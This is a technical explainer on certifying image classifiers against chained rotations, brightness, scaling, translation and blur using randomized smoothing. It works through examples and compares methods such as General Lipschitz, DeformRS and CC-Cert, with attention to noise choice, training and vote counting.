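This example uses a CIFAR-10 image, noise levels σ = 0.05 and σ_b = 0.2, and a brightness range of b₀ = 0.2. It assumes that the bound on M_S is 0.05, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not a measured result. Rotation and brightness then each account for one noise unit.

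| Attack | Distance in noise units | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 1 | 0.841 |
| Rotation, then brightness | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 | 0.921 |
| Rotation, brightness and a perturbation with r = 0.05 | √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 | 0.987 |

If the attacker changes only the brightness, the base classifier can misclassify nearly 16% of the noisy copies and still be certified. Adding rotation lowers this limit to about 8%, and the rule now applies at every tested angle. With the extra perturbation, the limit is only 1.3%. In practice, the classifier has to do slightly better than this because p_A is a statistical lower bound.

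An image with a p_A of 0.95 at its weakest angle would have a radius R of 0.082. It would be certified for rotation and brightness, where Corollary 5 requires R to be more than 0.071, but not with the perturbation added, where Corollary 6 requires more than 0.112.

Certifying rotation and brightness separately and adding their distances would give 2 noise units and require a p_A above 0.977 instead of 0.921. The perturbation raises the required p_A so much because it shares the pixel noise with the rotation error. If a separate noise source covered the perturbation, still at a distance of one unit, the total would be √3 units and a p_A of 0.958 would be enough.

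A finer grid makes the certificate easier to obtain. Halving M_S to 0.025, which takes roughly twice as many tested angles, lowers the requirement from 0.921 to 0.868 for rotation with brightness, and from 0.987 to 0.964 when the perturbation is included. Further refinement helps less and less, and the brightness range and the perturbation would require 0.921 even if M_S were zero.

### When the brightness change comes first

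In Corollary 5, the brightness change comes after the rotation, so it raises the black pixels outside the circle from 0 to b. In the reverse order, those pixels stay at 0. Inside the circle, the order makes no difference because the interpolation weights add up to one.

The two orders differ too much outside the circle for a certificate for one to apply to the other. On a CIFAR-10 image, the difference affects 284 pixels with three colour values each, or 852 numbers. At b = 0.2, the two resulting images are 0.2 × √852, or about 5.8, apart. Pixel noise with σ = 0.05 could not certify a radius above 0.19, even with 100,000 unanimous votes.

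The defender can remove the difference by blackening the area outside the circle again on every noisy copy, as the last step before the base classifier. The base classifier then receives the same pictures whichever change came first. The proof works for any base classifier, including one that begins with this step, so Corollary 5 covers both orders. The votes that determine p_A must also come from copies blackened in this way.

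Scaling leaves a wider black border the more the picture shrinks, so one fixed circle is not enough. To handle attackers who fill the border with something other than black, Li and colleagues suggest blackening every pixel that the smallest permitted scale would leave empty. If this is the last step before the base classifier, the order of the scaling and the brightness change also stops mattering. However, with a smallest scale of 0.7, blackening removes more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving only the central 22 by 22 pixels.

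## Certifying several geometric steps, and chains without a closed formula

When a brightness change follows a rotation, only the angle needs a grid. If an attacker combines geometric steps, such as scaling a picture and then shifting it, the defender may need a grid over two or three parameters. Other chains need no grid, but their certificates are hard to work out by hand. Researchers have proposed several alternatives for both cases, but the guarantees they provide are not all the same.

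### Scaling followed by translation

Suppose a chain scales a picture by a factor s about its centre and then shifts it by t. On a continuous plane, without pixels, a point at position p from the centre moves to sp + t. One pass with (s₁, t₁) and a second with (s₂, t₂) move it to

s₂(s₁p + t₁) + t₂ = s₁s₂p + (s₂t₁ + t₂).

Scaling by s₁ and shifting by t₁, then scaling by s₂ and shifting by t₂, equals a single pass with scale factor s₁s₂ and shift s₂t₁ + t₂, because the second scaling also applies to the first shift.

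For example, suppose the first pass enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.2 and shifts it 5 pixels right, and the second halves it and shifts it 3 pixels right. A point 10 pixels right of the centre moves to 17 and then to 11.5. The formula gives a scale factor of 0.6 and a shift of 5.5, which also puts the point at 11.5.

So the chain is resolvable on the plane. It follows the same law as contrast and then brightness, with positions in place of pixel values, and is likewise not additive. The smoothing noise also scales the attacker's shift. If t₁ is 20 pixels, a random scale factor of 1.1 adds 2 pixels to the total shift.

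Resampling breaks the law on real images. According to the law, halving a row of pixels and then doubling it should return the original row. Suppose the row is black except for one white pixel just right of the centre. To halve it with bilinear interpolation, software gives each new pixel the value of the old pixel twice as far from the centre. It reads the old pixels at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and skips the white one at position 1. The halved row is all black, and it stays black when doubled.

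No other scale factor and shift can fix this, because the same parameters must work for every picture. If the white pixel is at the centre instead, halving keeps it, and doubling turns it into three pixels with values 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Only an enlargement by two without a shift gives that result in a single pass. But that enlargement would give the first row a white pixel at position 2, while halving and then doubling makes the row black.

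The law still fails if the attacker can only shift by whole pixels, because a shift of 5 pixels followed by a scale factor of 0.9 amounts to a shift of 4.5 pixels, which requires interpolation. Enlarging a picture also pushes its edges out of the frame, and shrinking it afterwards does not bring them back.

### What a grid over several parameters costs

As with rotation alone, the defender can test a grid of parameter values and use pixel noise to cover the gaps, but the grid needs an axis for every parameter that does not resolve. The figures in the table apply if each axis has 556 values, the number Li and colleagues used for rotation on CIFAR-10, and each vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies.

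| Parameters on the grid | Votes per image | Classifications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 556 | 5.6 million |
| Angle and scale, or scale and horizontal shift | 309,136 | 3.1 billion |
| Scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift | 172 million | 1.7 trillion |

Li and colleagues usually certified a CIFAR-10 image in less than 200 seconds on one GPU. At the same speed per vote, a two-axis grid could take up to 31 hours per image, or about 21 months for their 500 test images.

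Even this estimate may be too low. An image between grid points now differs from the nearest tested one in both parameters, and the two differences can add up. Keeping the interpolation error as small as before could require twice as many values on each axis, or about 1.2 million votes.

The finer grid used to bound the interpolation error grows too. For rotation it has about 111,000 pictures, which Li and colleagues process in less than 2 seconds. Adding a second axis of the same density would make 12 billion pictures, which would take up to two and a half days at that speed. Computing the error bound takes a small share of the time for one parameter, but with two it could take longer than collecting the votes.

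The loss in certified radius is small by comparison. Dividing the permitted 0.1% failure probability among 309,136 votes instead of 556 lowers the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous copies can certify from about 3.0σ to about 2.9σ.

Li and colleagues advise against long chains partly because they require so many samples, but scaling followed by translation needs far fewer samples if the attacker can shift the picture only by whole pixels. There are 81 such shifts of up to 5 pixels in any direction, including no shift, so the defender can test each one at every scale on the grid. With 556 scales, this takes 45,036 votes. The error bound for scaling alone still applies if black fills the gap that the shift leaves, because shifting two pictures this way never increases the pixel distance between them.

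### General Lipschitz: computing the certificate numerically

Some chains resolve but have no convenient formula. One example is gamma correction followed by a contrast change, which turns a pixel value x into c·x^g. A second pass gives

c₂(c₁x^(g₁))^(g₂) = c₂c₁^(g₂) · x^(g₁g₂).

The exponents multiply, and the second step's exponent also applies to the first step's contrast factor. In logarithms, this is the same law as for scaling and translation, with g as the scale factor and ln c as the shift. Gamma correction and contrast act on each pixel separately, so no resampling breaks the law.

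Li and colleagues' general theorem applies to such chains in principle, but using it requires deriving the noise distribution after the attack and solving the resulting condition. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) replace this derivation with a numerical procedure. They smooth over the chain's parameters, as for any resolvable transformation, and then bound how fast the vote shares can change as the attacker moves away from the unaltered picture.

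Let h be the combined vote share of all the wrong classes, and β the attacker's parameters. The derivation has three steps:

1. For given values of h and β, find the base classifier whose wrong share grows fastest as the attack gets stronger. Each random copy has a score, which is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability density changes as β moves. The worst classifier mislabels exactly the copies with the highest scores, up to a total share of h.
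2. Bound this fastest growth by a product p(h)g(β), which separates the effect of the current vote from the effect of the current attack.
3. Divide by p(h) and add up both sides along a path from β₀, the parameters that leave the picture unchanged, to β. This produces two functions: ξ(h), the integral of 1/p(h), and ĝ(β), the sum of g along the path.

Theorem 1 of Korzh and colleagues then guarantees the same label along the entire path if the correct class starts with a share p_A above one half and

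ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − p_A).

The left-hand side measures the strength of the chain's attack, and the right-hand side measures the strength needed to raise the total probability of the wrong classes from 1 − p_A to one half.

Brightness changes show why the limit on how fast the wrong share can grow should depend on its current size. With Gaussian brightness noise of 0.4, a further brightness change of 0.01 can raise the wrong share by about 1 percentage point when it is near 50%, but by only 0.07 points when it is 1%. If p_A is 0.99, applying the limit for each value of the wrong share as it grows certifies a brightness shift of 0.93, while using the highest limit throughout would certify only 0.49. In this case ξ(h) equals σΦ⁻¹(h), so the theorem reduces to the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

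For other chains, the defender estimates both functions by sampling:

1. Choose a grid of attack parameters, and draw random smoothing parameters at each grid point.
2. Compute the score of every draw from the noise density and the resolving function.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest. The sum of the highest scores up to a share h, divided by the number of draws, estimates the fastest growth at that share.
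4. At each grid point, record the largest of these growth rates as g(β) and divide the others by it. For each share, the largest ratio over the whole grid is p(h).
5. Add up 1/p(h) and g(β) to obtain ξ and ĝ.

This grid takes far less computation than the one for rotation because it requires no votes from the network. Korzh and colleagues compute the functions once for each combination of network and chain, which took them 170 seconds for contrast with brightness and 3.4 seconds for gamma correction. Each image then needs one vote and a check of the inequality.

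A check at one β covers only the path to it. To certify a range of contrast and brightness values, the defender has to check every point on the range's boundary, because the straight paths to those points fill the range. Korzh and colleagues check a finite set of points and report almost the same results with 11, 41 or 101 points per axis.

Their tests on ImageNet include these chains:

| Chain | Attack range |
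|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | Contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4, brightness within 0.4 |
| Gamma correction and contrast | Power 0.8 to 1.4, contrast factor 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Brightness and translation | Brightness within 0.2, shifts within 56 pixels on each axis |
| Contrast and translation | Contrast factor 0.8 to 1.2, shifts within 25 pixels |
| Contrast, brightness and translation | Contrast factor 0.8 to 1.2, brightness within 0.2, shifts within 15 pixels |
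| Translation, blur, brightness and contrast | Shifts within 3 pixels, blur parameter 1 to 3, brightness within 0.1, contrast factor 0.95 to 1.05 |

The method works poorly when a chain combines translation with a wide range of contrast. Korzh and colleagues call the resulting classifiers "over smoothed" because the random changes are so strong that the correct class often gets less than half of the votes, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. They certify only 6% of the test images for contrast, brightness and translation together.

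The theorem is exact, but the procedure only estimates ξ and ĝ by sampling, and the stated failure probability of 0.1% covers only the vote. A maximum over a finite grid can miss the true maximum, which makes p(h) too small. Since the proof divides by p(h), the certificate is then too generous.

The appendix to the preprint version, *General Lipschitz* (2023), discusses these errors. Coarser grids gave larger values of ξ, though in the example shown they also gave larger values of ĝ, which makes the certificate stricter. The appendix also considers the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the distance between a sampled distribution and the true one. An accuracy of 0.01 requires about 38,000 draws. But the procedure depends on the inverse of the distribution, and the appendix acknowledges that the inequality guarantees nothing about the inverse. The certificates are therefore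 careful numerical estimates and not complete proofs, unless a formula for ξ and ĝ is available, as it is for brightness.

General Lipschitz covers only resolvable chains, so it cannot certify rotation, scaling on a pixel grid, or gamma correction followed by brightness. *GSmooth* (2022), by Hao and colleagues, extends a similar theorem for resolvable transformations to general ones. According to Korzh and colleagues, the extension needs a surrogate network, which imitates the transformation, and does not scale to large datasets.

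### DeformRS: smoothing over pixel positions

A geometric change can also be written as a rule for where each new pixel gets its value. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *DeformRS*, build their certificate on such rules. For a new pixel at position (n, m), measured from the centre, the software reads the old picture at

(n + an + bm + e, m + cn + dm + f).

The six numbers a to f can describe any affine change, including rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They can also describe any chain of these changes, because one affine change followed by another is itself an affine change.

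The method, DeformRS-Par, adds random noise to the six numbers, resamples the original picture once according to the result, and takes a vote over many such copies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the label stays the same as long as

√(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²) ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

To certify a chain, the defender finds the largest value of the left-hand side over the attack range. For a rotation by θ, a scaling by α and a shift (t_u, t_v), the left-hand side is

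√(2 + 2α² − 4α cos θ + t_u² + t_v²),

in coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the picture. Alfarra and colleagues consider rotations within 10 degrees, scale factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of up to 5 pixels on CIFAR-10. The largest value is 0.503. With σ = 0.3, one of the noise levels they tried, p_A would have to exceed 0.953. A single vote is enough for three geometric steps that would otherwise need a grid with up to four axes.

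This saving applies only if the software does all the resampling. The definition of the smoothed classifier combines the attacker's parameters and the random noise in one rule, which the software applies to the original picture. The proof compares two sets of parameters for the same original, with a single interpolation each time. An attacker who submits a finished image file has already interpolated once, and the classifier then interpolates again. The proof does not bound the difference between interpolating once and interpolating twice, so the guarantee does not cover an image that the attacker has already resampled.

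The guarantee would not carry over even at unlimited resolution, because the parameters of successive affine changes do not add. DeformRS-Par represents a scale factor of 1.2 as 0.2, its difference from 1. Adding a random 0.1 to this parameter gives a factor of 1.3, but scaling a picture by 1.2 and then by 1.1 gives a factor of 1.32.

Certification is much easier when the classifier has the original image. For rotation, Alfarra and colleagues draw random angles from a uniform distribution. When that distribution covers the full circle, as in one of their settings, the smoothed classifier votes over the same set of angles whichever angle the attacker chooses, so its answer cannot change. If the classifier instead received a file the attacker had already rotated, this would hold only if rotating an image twice gave exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the combined angle.

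The guarantee is therefore useful when an attacker controls the settings of a system that produces the picture itself. Alfarra and colleagues give simulators as an example. They acknowledge that their results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues, who assume a different kind of attacker.

Alfarra and colleagues also certify richer families of changes. One version smooths over eight numbers describing wave-like warps of the image. Another, DeformRS-VF, lets every pixel move independently, which requires 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. This generality is wasteful when all the pixels move together, just as pixel noise is wasteful against brightness changes. Shifting all 1,024 pixels by 2 pixels gives a total length of 2 × √1024, or 64, and they certify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a length of 2.

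### A guarantee for a random image or for the image received

Fischer and colleagues do cover files that the attacker has already resampled. They smooth over the angle and use pixel noise to absorb the interpolation error. Their method has three versions, which differ in how they bound that error.

BaseSPT leaves the error out. Its proof is valid for additive transformations, but for rotation on pixels it is only a heuristic.

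DistSPT estimates the error from a sample of images. For each image, the defender draws random angles and computes the largest error that any angle in the attacker's range could cause. The calculation carries a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through both rotations, so it covers the whole range at once. The defender then picks a bound E that is larger than most of these errors and a small failure probability α_E. An image passes if, over the random angles, its error stays below E with a probability of at least 1 − α_E. The defender counts the passing images in a fresh sample and uses that count to compute a lower bound q_E on the probability that a new image would pass.

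The certified radius becomes

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − α_E) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + α_E)),

which treats every random angle with too large an error as a lost vote. With angle noise of 20 degrees, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, setting α_E to 0.01 would reduce the radius from 32.9 to 31.1 degrees.

The probability q_E is over the choice of image, not the choice of angle. For a random image from the same source as the sample, the guarantee holds with probability q_E, and it then covers every angle within the certified range. But if q_E is 0.99, about one image in a hundred may lack this protection, and DistSPT does not identify which images those are. An attacker who can also choose the image could look for one with unusually fine detail, which interpolation damages most. The guarantee is even weaker on ImageNet, where, according to Li and colleagues, DistSPT certifies only against random attacks, which draw their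 angles from a fixed distribution.

IndivSPT gives a guarantee for the particular picture received, though it still relies on sampling random angles and so has a small chance of being wrong. The defender knows neither the original picture nor the angle. But every pixel in the received picture is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, and the permitted angles limit what the weights can be. Each received pixel therefore restricts the values that nearby original pixels could have had. The defender combines these restrictions and refines them repeatedly to get a range for every pixel of the original, then bounds the interpolation error over all the pictures within those ranges.

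None of this extends directly to scaling followed by translation. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues requires parameters that add when transformations are composed on the continuous plane, as rotation angles do, and the parameters of scaling followed by translation do not add in this way.

### When the attack itself is random

Another way to avoid the computation a large grid requires is not to cover every parameter value. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2022) takes a probabilistic approach instead. Korzh and colleagues place it among the methods that estimate how likely a model is to fail under a parameterised attack, for use when stronger guarantees cannot be obtained.

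If a defender draws 10,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, translation and gamma correction, and the classifier labels all 10,000 altered pictures correctly, then with 99.9% confidence the probability of failure on another random draw is below 0.07%. This bound requires neither a resolvable chain nor a bound on interpolation error, and the number of draws is the same for one parameter as for ten.

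The bound does not guarantee that every parameter value is safe. Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly at all rotations within 30 degrees except those between 12.00 and 12.01 degrees. A random angle falls into that gap about once in 6,000 draws, and a test with 10,000 draws would miss it about 19% of the time. An attacker who finds the gap can cause an error on every attempt. The picture could not receive a worst-case certificate for the full range.

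Longer chains make such gaps harder to find by chance. With five parameters, a region that spans a tenth of each range contains one combination in 100,000, and 10,000 random draws would miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who can use the network's errors to guide the search step by step does not have to rely on random draws.

A bound on random failures is enough when nobody is choosing the parameters. A camera on a vibrating mount tilts by angles that do not depend on which ones the classifier gets wrong, and its operator may accept one error in several thousand pictures. The operator still has to test with a realistic distribution of parameters. If no combination of parameters is more than three times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most three times the probability measured in the test. No such multiple exists for an attacker who always submits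 the same angle, so the operator then needs a worst-case proof.

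## Choosing the noise, training the classifier and sampling

A worst-case certificate requires the top-class probability p_A to exceed a threshold, which depends on the attack range and the smoothing noise. More noise lowers the threshold, but it also lowers p_A by making the random copies harder to recognise. Training can raise p_A again. The number of copies limits how high a p_A the defender can prove.

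### One noise scale for each step

As with rotation and brightness, all the steps of a chain share one budget. How much of it each smoothed step uses depends on the step's attack range divided by its noise scale. More noise for one step reduces the amount that step uses, but it can weaken the vote for the whole chain.

The defender should therefore find out which step weakens the certificate most. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certify a chain with a squared blur radius of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and contrast and brightness changes within 20%. They use exponential noise with a mean of 5 for blur, and Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 20 pixels for shifts and 0.4 for contrast and brightness. The strongest blur in this range can multiply the share of mislabelled copies by up to e^(10/5), or about 7, so the certificate holds only if the base classifier mislabels no more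 than about 0.5% of the random copies. The table shows how this limit changes with the noise.

| Setting | Share of copies the base classifier may mislabel |
|---|---|
| Noise as Li and colleagues chose it | 0.5% |
| Shift noise doubled to 40 pixels | 0.6% |
| Blur noise doubled to a mean of 10 | 2.2% |
| No blur in the chain | 9.7% |

Doubling the shift noise gains almost nothing because shifts use little of the budget. Doubling the blur noise allows more than four times as many errors, but this helps only if the stronger blur increases the network's errors by a smaller factor. The defender has to train and test the network to find out.

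### Why exponential noise suits blur

For blur, Li and colleagues compared exponential noise with uniform noise and a folded Gaussian, a bell curve whose negative half is flipped onto the positive side. None of the three distributions has negative values. They gave all three the same variance and left the other settings unchanged. Exponential noise produced the largest average certified radius on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the MNIST handwritten digits.

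The reason lies in a special property of the exponential distribution. If the attacker blurs the picture by α, the random copies of the attacked picture follow the same distribution as those copies of the original whose blur exceeds α. With a mean of m, these make up a fraction e^(−α/m) of the original copies. In the worst case, all of the base classifier's errors fall within that fraction. The label is still safe if the errors fill less than half of it:

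1 − p_A < ½ · e^(−α/m).

Similar calculations for the other two distributions give the largest squared blur radius that each can certify. In this table, all three distributions have a standard deviation of 10.

| p_A | Exponential | Folded Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.90 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | 39.1 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.999 | 62.1 | 43.4 | 17.3 |

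Exponential noise is slightly worse when the vote is weak and much better when the vote is strong. Uniform noise cannot certify a blur larger than half its width, because such a blur moves most of the attacked copies outside the range of the original ones.

### Noise levels tested on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of noise, using the same noise for training and smoothing each time. Each cell in the table gives the noise scale, then the certified accuracy, with the benign accuracy in brackets.

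| Attack range | Least noise | Middle | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within 30° | 0.25: 9.8% (55.6%) | 0.5: 30.4% (46.2%) | 1.0: 20.0% (32.2%) |
| Scaling within 30% | 0.25: 7.2% (58.8%) | 0.5: 26.4% (50.8%) | 1.0: 17.4% (33.8%) |
| Brightness within 40% | 0.3: 70.2% (73.2%) | 0.4: 70.0% (72.2%) | 0.5: 67.6% (69.4%) |
| Contrast within 40% | 0.3: 58.4% (72.8%) | 0.4: 63.6% (71.4%) | 0.5: 65.0% (68.6%) |
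| Shifts within 100 pixels | 20: 0.0% (70.0%) | 30: 50.0% (72.6%) | 40: 55.4% (70.0%) |
| Squared blur radius up to 36 | 5: 0.0% (63.4%) | 10: 51.6% (59.2%) | 20: 48.4% (53.2%) |

For rotation, a noise level of 0.25 is too low and 1.0 is too high. At 0.25, the smoothed classifier labels more than half of the images correctly, but only 18% of those get a certificate, because the certified radius is usually too small to cover the interpolation error. At 1.0, 62% of the correctly labelled images get a certificate, but the classifier labels few images correctly because the noise hides so much of the picture.

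Testing more angles is an alternative to adding pixel noise, because halving the interpolation error reduces the ratio of that error to the noise level as much as doubling the noise does.

More noise improves certification against contrast changes but helps little with brightness changes, because contrast changes require a higher p_A. At a noise scale of 0.3 for both, certifying an image against a 40% brightness change requires a p_A above 0.909. Certifying it against a 40% cut in contrast requires one above 0.999, because the cut also changes the spread of the brightness noise. Raising the scale to 0.5 lowers these thresholds to 0.788 and 0.983. Most images already passed the brightness threshold at the smaller scale, so lowering it certifies few more.

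Li and colleagues conclude that a wide range of noise levels usually works. The brightness results support this, but a low noise level can fail badly, as the two zeros in the table show.

### The ceiling set by the number of copies

The zero for shifts follows from the number of copies alone. If the true top-class probability is p, then all n copies receive the leading label with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the statistical test can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below the permitted error of 0.1%. The best possible lower bound on p_A is therefore

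0.001^(1/n).

With 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.999931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.81, no certificate based on Gaussian noise can cover more than 3.81 standard deviations, however good the network is. For exponential noise, the same bound limits the certified blur to 8.9 times the mean of the noise.

| Copies, all with the same label | Gaussian ceiling, in standard deviations | Exponential ceiling, in means |
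|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 6.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 11.2 |

With a noise scale of 20 pixels, a shift of 100 pixels is five standard deviations. No image could have been certified against that shift using 100,000 copies, because it would take about 24 million copies that all receive the same label. With a scale of 30 pixels, the shift is 3.33 standard deviations. An image can then be certified if the base classifier mislabels at most 23 of its 100,000 copies, and half of the test images pass.

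The ceiling does not explain the zero for blur, because exponential noise with a mean of 5 could certify a squared radius of up to about 44, and the attack range ends at 36. To certify that whole range, the base classifier may mislabel at most 19 of the 100,000 copies, nearly the same limit as for the shifts at a scale of 30.

A likely reason is that the network rarely saw strong blur in training. Exponential noise with a mean of 5 exceeds 36 in about one picture in 1,300, compared with one in 37 for a mean of 10. Large shifts were also rare, but they leave most of a picture's detail intact, unlike heavy blur.

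The defender can quickly check a chain against these ceilings before training. If the chain's steps together exceed the ceiling, no network can be certified against it, and the defender needs more noise, a smaller attack range or more copies.

### Training the base classifier

The proof holds for any base classifier, so poor training reduces the number of certificates but does not make them false. An ordinary network often mislabels the randomly altered copies of a picture, so Li and colleagues train on such copies, a technique called data augmentation.

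For chains without rotation or scaling, the random alterations in training usually follow the smoothing noise. There are two exceptions:

- For contrast with brightness on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues train with a noise scale of 0.4 and smooth with 0.6. They found that smoothing with more noise than the network saw in training improved certified accuracy for large attack ranges.
- For the four-step chain, they add a little pixel noise in training, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This prepares the network for alterations outside the chain, and the smoothed classifier doesn't use it.

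Rotation and scaling need a different approach, because the smoothing noise does not include them. In training, Li and colleagues rotate each picture by a random angle and then add the smoothing's pixel and brightness noise. They draw the angles from a slightly wider range than the attacker's, within 35 degrees for an attack range of 30 and within 12.5 degrees for a range of 10. For attacks that scale by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, they train on factors from 0.65 to 1.35. The wider range provides training examples on both sides of each end of the attack range.

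If the certificate allows only a few errors, the network must label almost every random copy of a picture correctly. Li and colleagues therefore use consistency regularization (Jeong and Shin, 2020), which adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's predictions differ between random copies of the same picture.

On CIFAR-10, they train a 110-layer network from scratch for 150 passes through the training data. On ImageNet, they fine-tune a 50-layer network for two passes. For rotation and scaling, they start from a network that other researchers had made robust to pixel noise, and for the other transformations, from a standard network.

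They did not tune the training settings, and they expect better training to raise their results. Their certified accuracies therefore depend on one fairly simple training recipe as well as on the strength of the proof.

### Counting the votes

For chains without rotation or scaling, Li and colleagues keep the test of Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 copies and a permitted error of 0.1%. The test converts the number of correct votes into a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the value of p_A at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 0.1%. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the right label, the bound is 0.989, compared with an observed share of 0.99. The bound uses the exact probabilities of the possible vote counts, so it is valid for any number of copies.

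For rotation and scaling, a full vote at every tested angle or scale would be slow. Li and colleagues save time with progressive sampling, which works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Classify a batch of 256 noisy copies of the picture at the first tested angle.
2. Compute the lower bound on p_A from all the votes so far at this angle.
3. If the bound gives a large enough radius, go to the next angle.
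4. Otherwise, add another batch and check again, up to a limit of about 10,000 copies.
5. If the angle still fails at the limit, stop and refuse the certificate.

This works because the certificate only requires p_A to exceed the threshold by any amount. In the earlier example, rotation followed by brightness required a p_A above 0.921. With 556 angles, a single unanimous batch of 256 gives a lower bound of 0.950, which is enough. If every angle passes this way, certifying the picture takes about 142,000 classifications instead of 5.6 million. Stopping at the first failed angle also saves time on pictures that cannot pass.

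### Error over many angles and repeated checks

Running hundreds of statistical tests does not give hundreds of chances for a false certificate. If the classifier's label can change within the attack range, at least one tested angle must have a true p_A at or below the threshold, because the proof would guarantee the label if every tested angle were above it. The picture and the network determine which angle this is before the defender draws any copies.

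A false certificate requires that angle to pass its own test, which happens with a probability of at most 0.1%. Requiring the other 555 angles to pass as well cannot make a false certificate more likely. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

Dividing the 0.1% among the angles, as Li and colleagues do, is therefore stricter than necessary if each angle gets one test with a fixed number of copies. It would be necessary if we published a separate bound for every angle and guaranteed that all of them hold at once. The division lowers the bound on p_A only slightly. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the right label, dividing the 0.1% by 556 lowers the bound from 0.987 to 0.985.

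Progressive sampling computes a new bound for the same angle after every batch and stops at the first success, so an angle that should fail gets many chances to pass by luck. With batches of 256, the algorithm checks each angle up to 40 times. If each check were allowed a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of wrongly passing an angle could be as high as 4%. The true figure would be lower, because successive checks share most of their votes.

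The algorithm that Li and colleagues give in their appendix has no separate correction for these checks, but each check uses the smaller permitted error that results from the division among the angles. With 556 angles and 40 checks, the chance of a false certificate is at most

40 × 0.1% / 556 = 0.007%.

Fixed-size tests would not require dividing the error among the angles, but here the division happens to cover the repeated checks, provided there are at least as many angles as checks. On ImageNet, the batch size of 128 allows up to 79 checks per angle. A defender who tests fewer than 79 angles, or who does not divide the error among them, should divide it by the number of checks.

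Another solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once, so the defender can check after every batch without increasing the error. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) uses confidence sequences for classifiers smoothed with pixel noise. The reported gains call for caution because one table gives the same certified accuracy of 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, when it would normally fall as the radius grows.

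### Running times

Li and colleagues measured the average time to certify one image on a single Tesla T4 graphics card.

| Chain | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | 43 s | 238 s |
| Contrast and brightness within 40% | 45 s | 326 s |
| Scaling within 30%, then brightness within 30% | 45 s | 1,402 s |
| Rotation within 30° | 141 s | 2,358 s |
| Rotation within 30°, then brightness within 20% | 157 s | 2,476 s |
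| The same, with an extra perturbation of 0.05 | 520 s | 3,464 s |

At these speeds, certifying 500 images against rotation and brightness changes takes about 22 hours on CIFAR-10 and 14 days on ImageNet. Certifying against the four-step chain is far faster because it needs only one vote per image. The attack range for this chain is smaller on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

Adding brightness to rotation takes only 5% more time on ImageNet and 11% more on CIFAR-10, because the number of tested angles stays the same. The extra perturbation also adds no angles, but it more than triples the CIFAR-10 time because its higher threshold for p_A requires more copies per angle. In the worked example, an angle with a unanimous vote needs five batches instead of one.

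### Newer ways to choose noise and estimate votes

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to improve the noise, the classifier or the estimation. All the gains they report are for pixel perturbations, so it is unclear how much their methods would help with chains of image changes.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, train a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image, because low noise works best for small certified radii and high noise for large ones. An attacker could try to change that choice, so the certificate covers only the radius within which both the noise level and the label stay the same. They split the permitted error between the two classifiers' votes, and their method takes about 60% more computation to classify an image. On CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracies 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than earlier methods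 of this type at radii from 0.5 to 1.0.

Their theorem guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain pixel distance of an image. The proof for rotation needs the same guarantee around the picture at each tested angle, so the two could in principle be combined, with a noise level suited to each rotated picture. Adding brightness noise would require extending the theorem.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, instead give each pixel its own noise scale. Their certificate divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's scale, just as the certificates for chains divide each step's range by that step's noise scale. They report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

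With uneven noise, the certified region is wider in some directions than in others. Hong and colleagues show that the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the smallest noise scale. Uneven noise might suit rotation, which moves the outer pixels furthest, but only if the directions with more noise match the differences that rotation causes.

Another approach is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier. However, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures differ from the originals, and differ more as the noise increases. They therefore train the classifier on cleaned pictures, choosing the noise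 to cause as much confusion as possible. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With rotation and brightness, the diffusion model would also have to handle tilted pictures, black corners and brightness shifts, which could make its errors larger.

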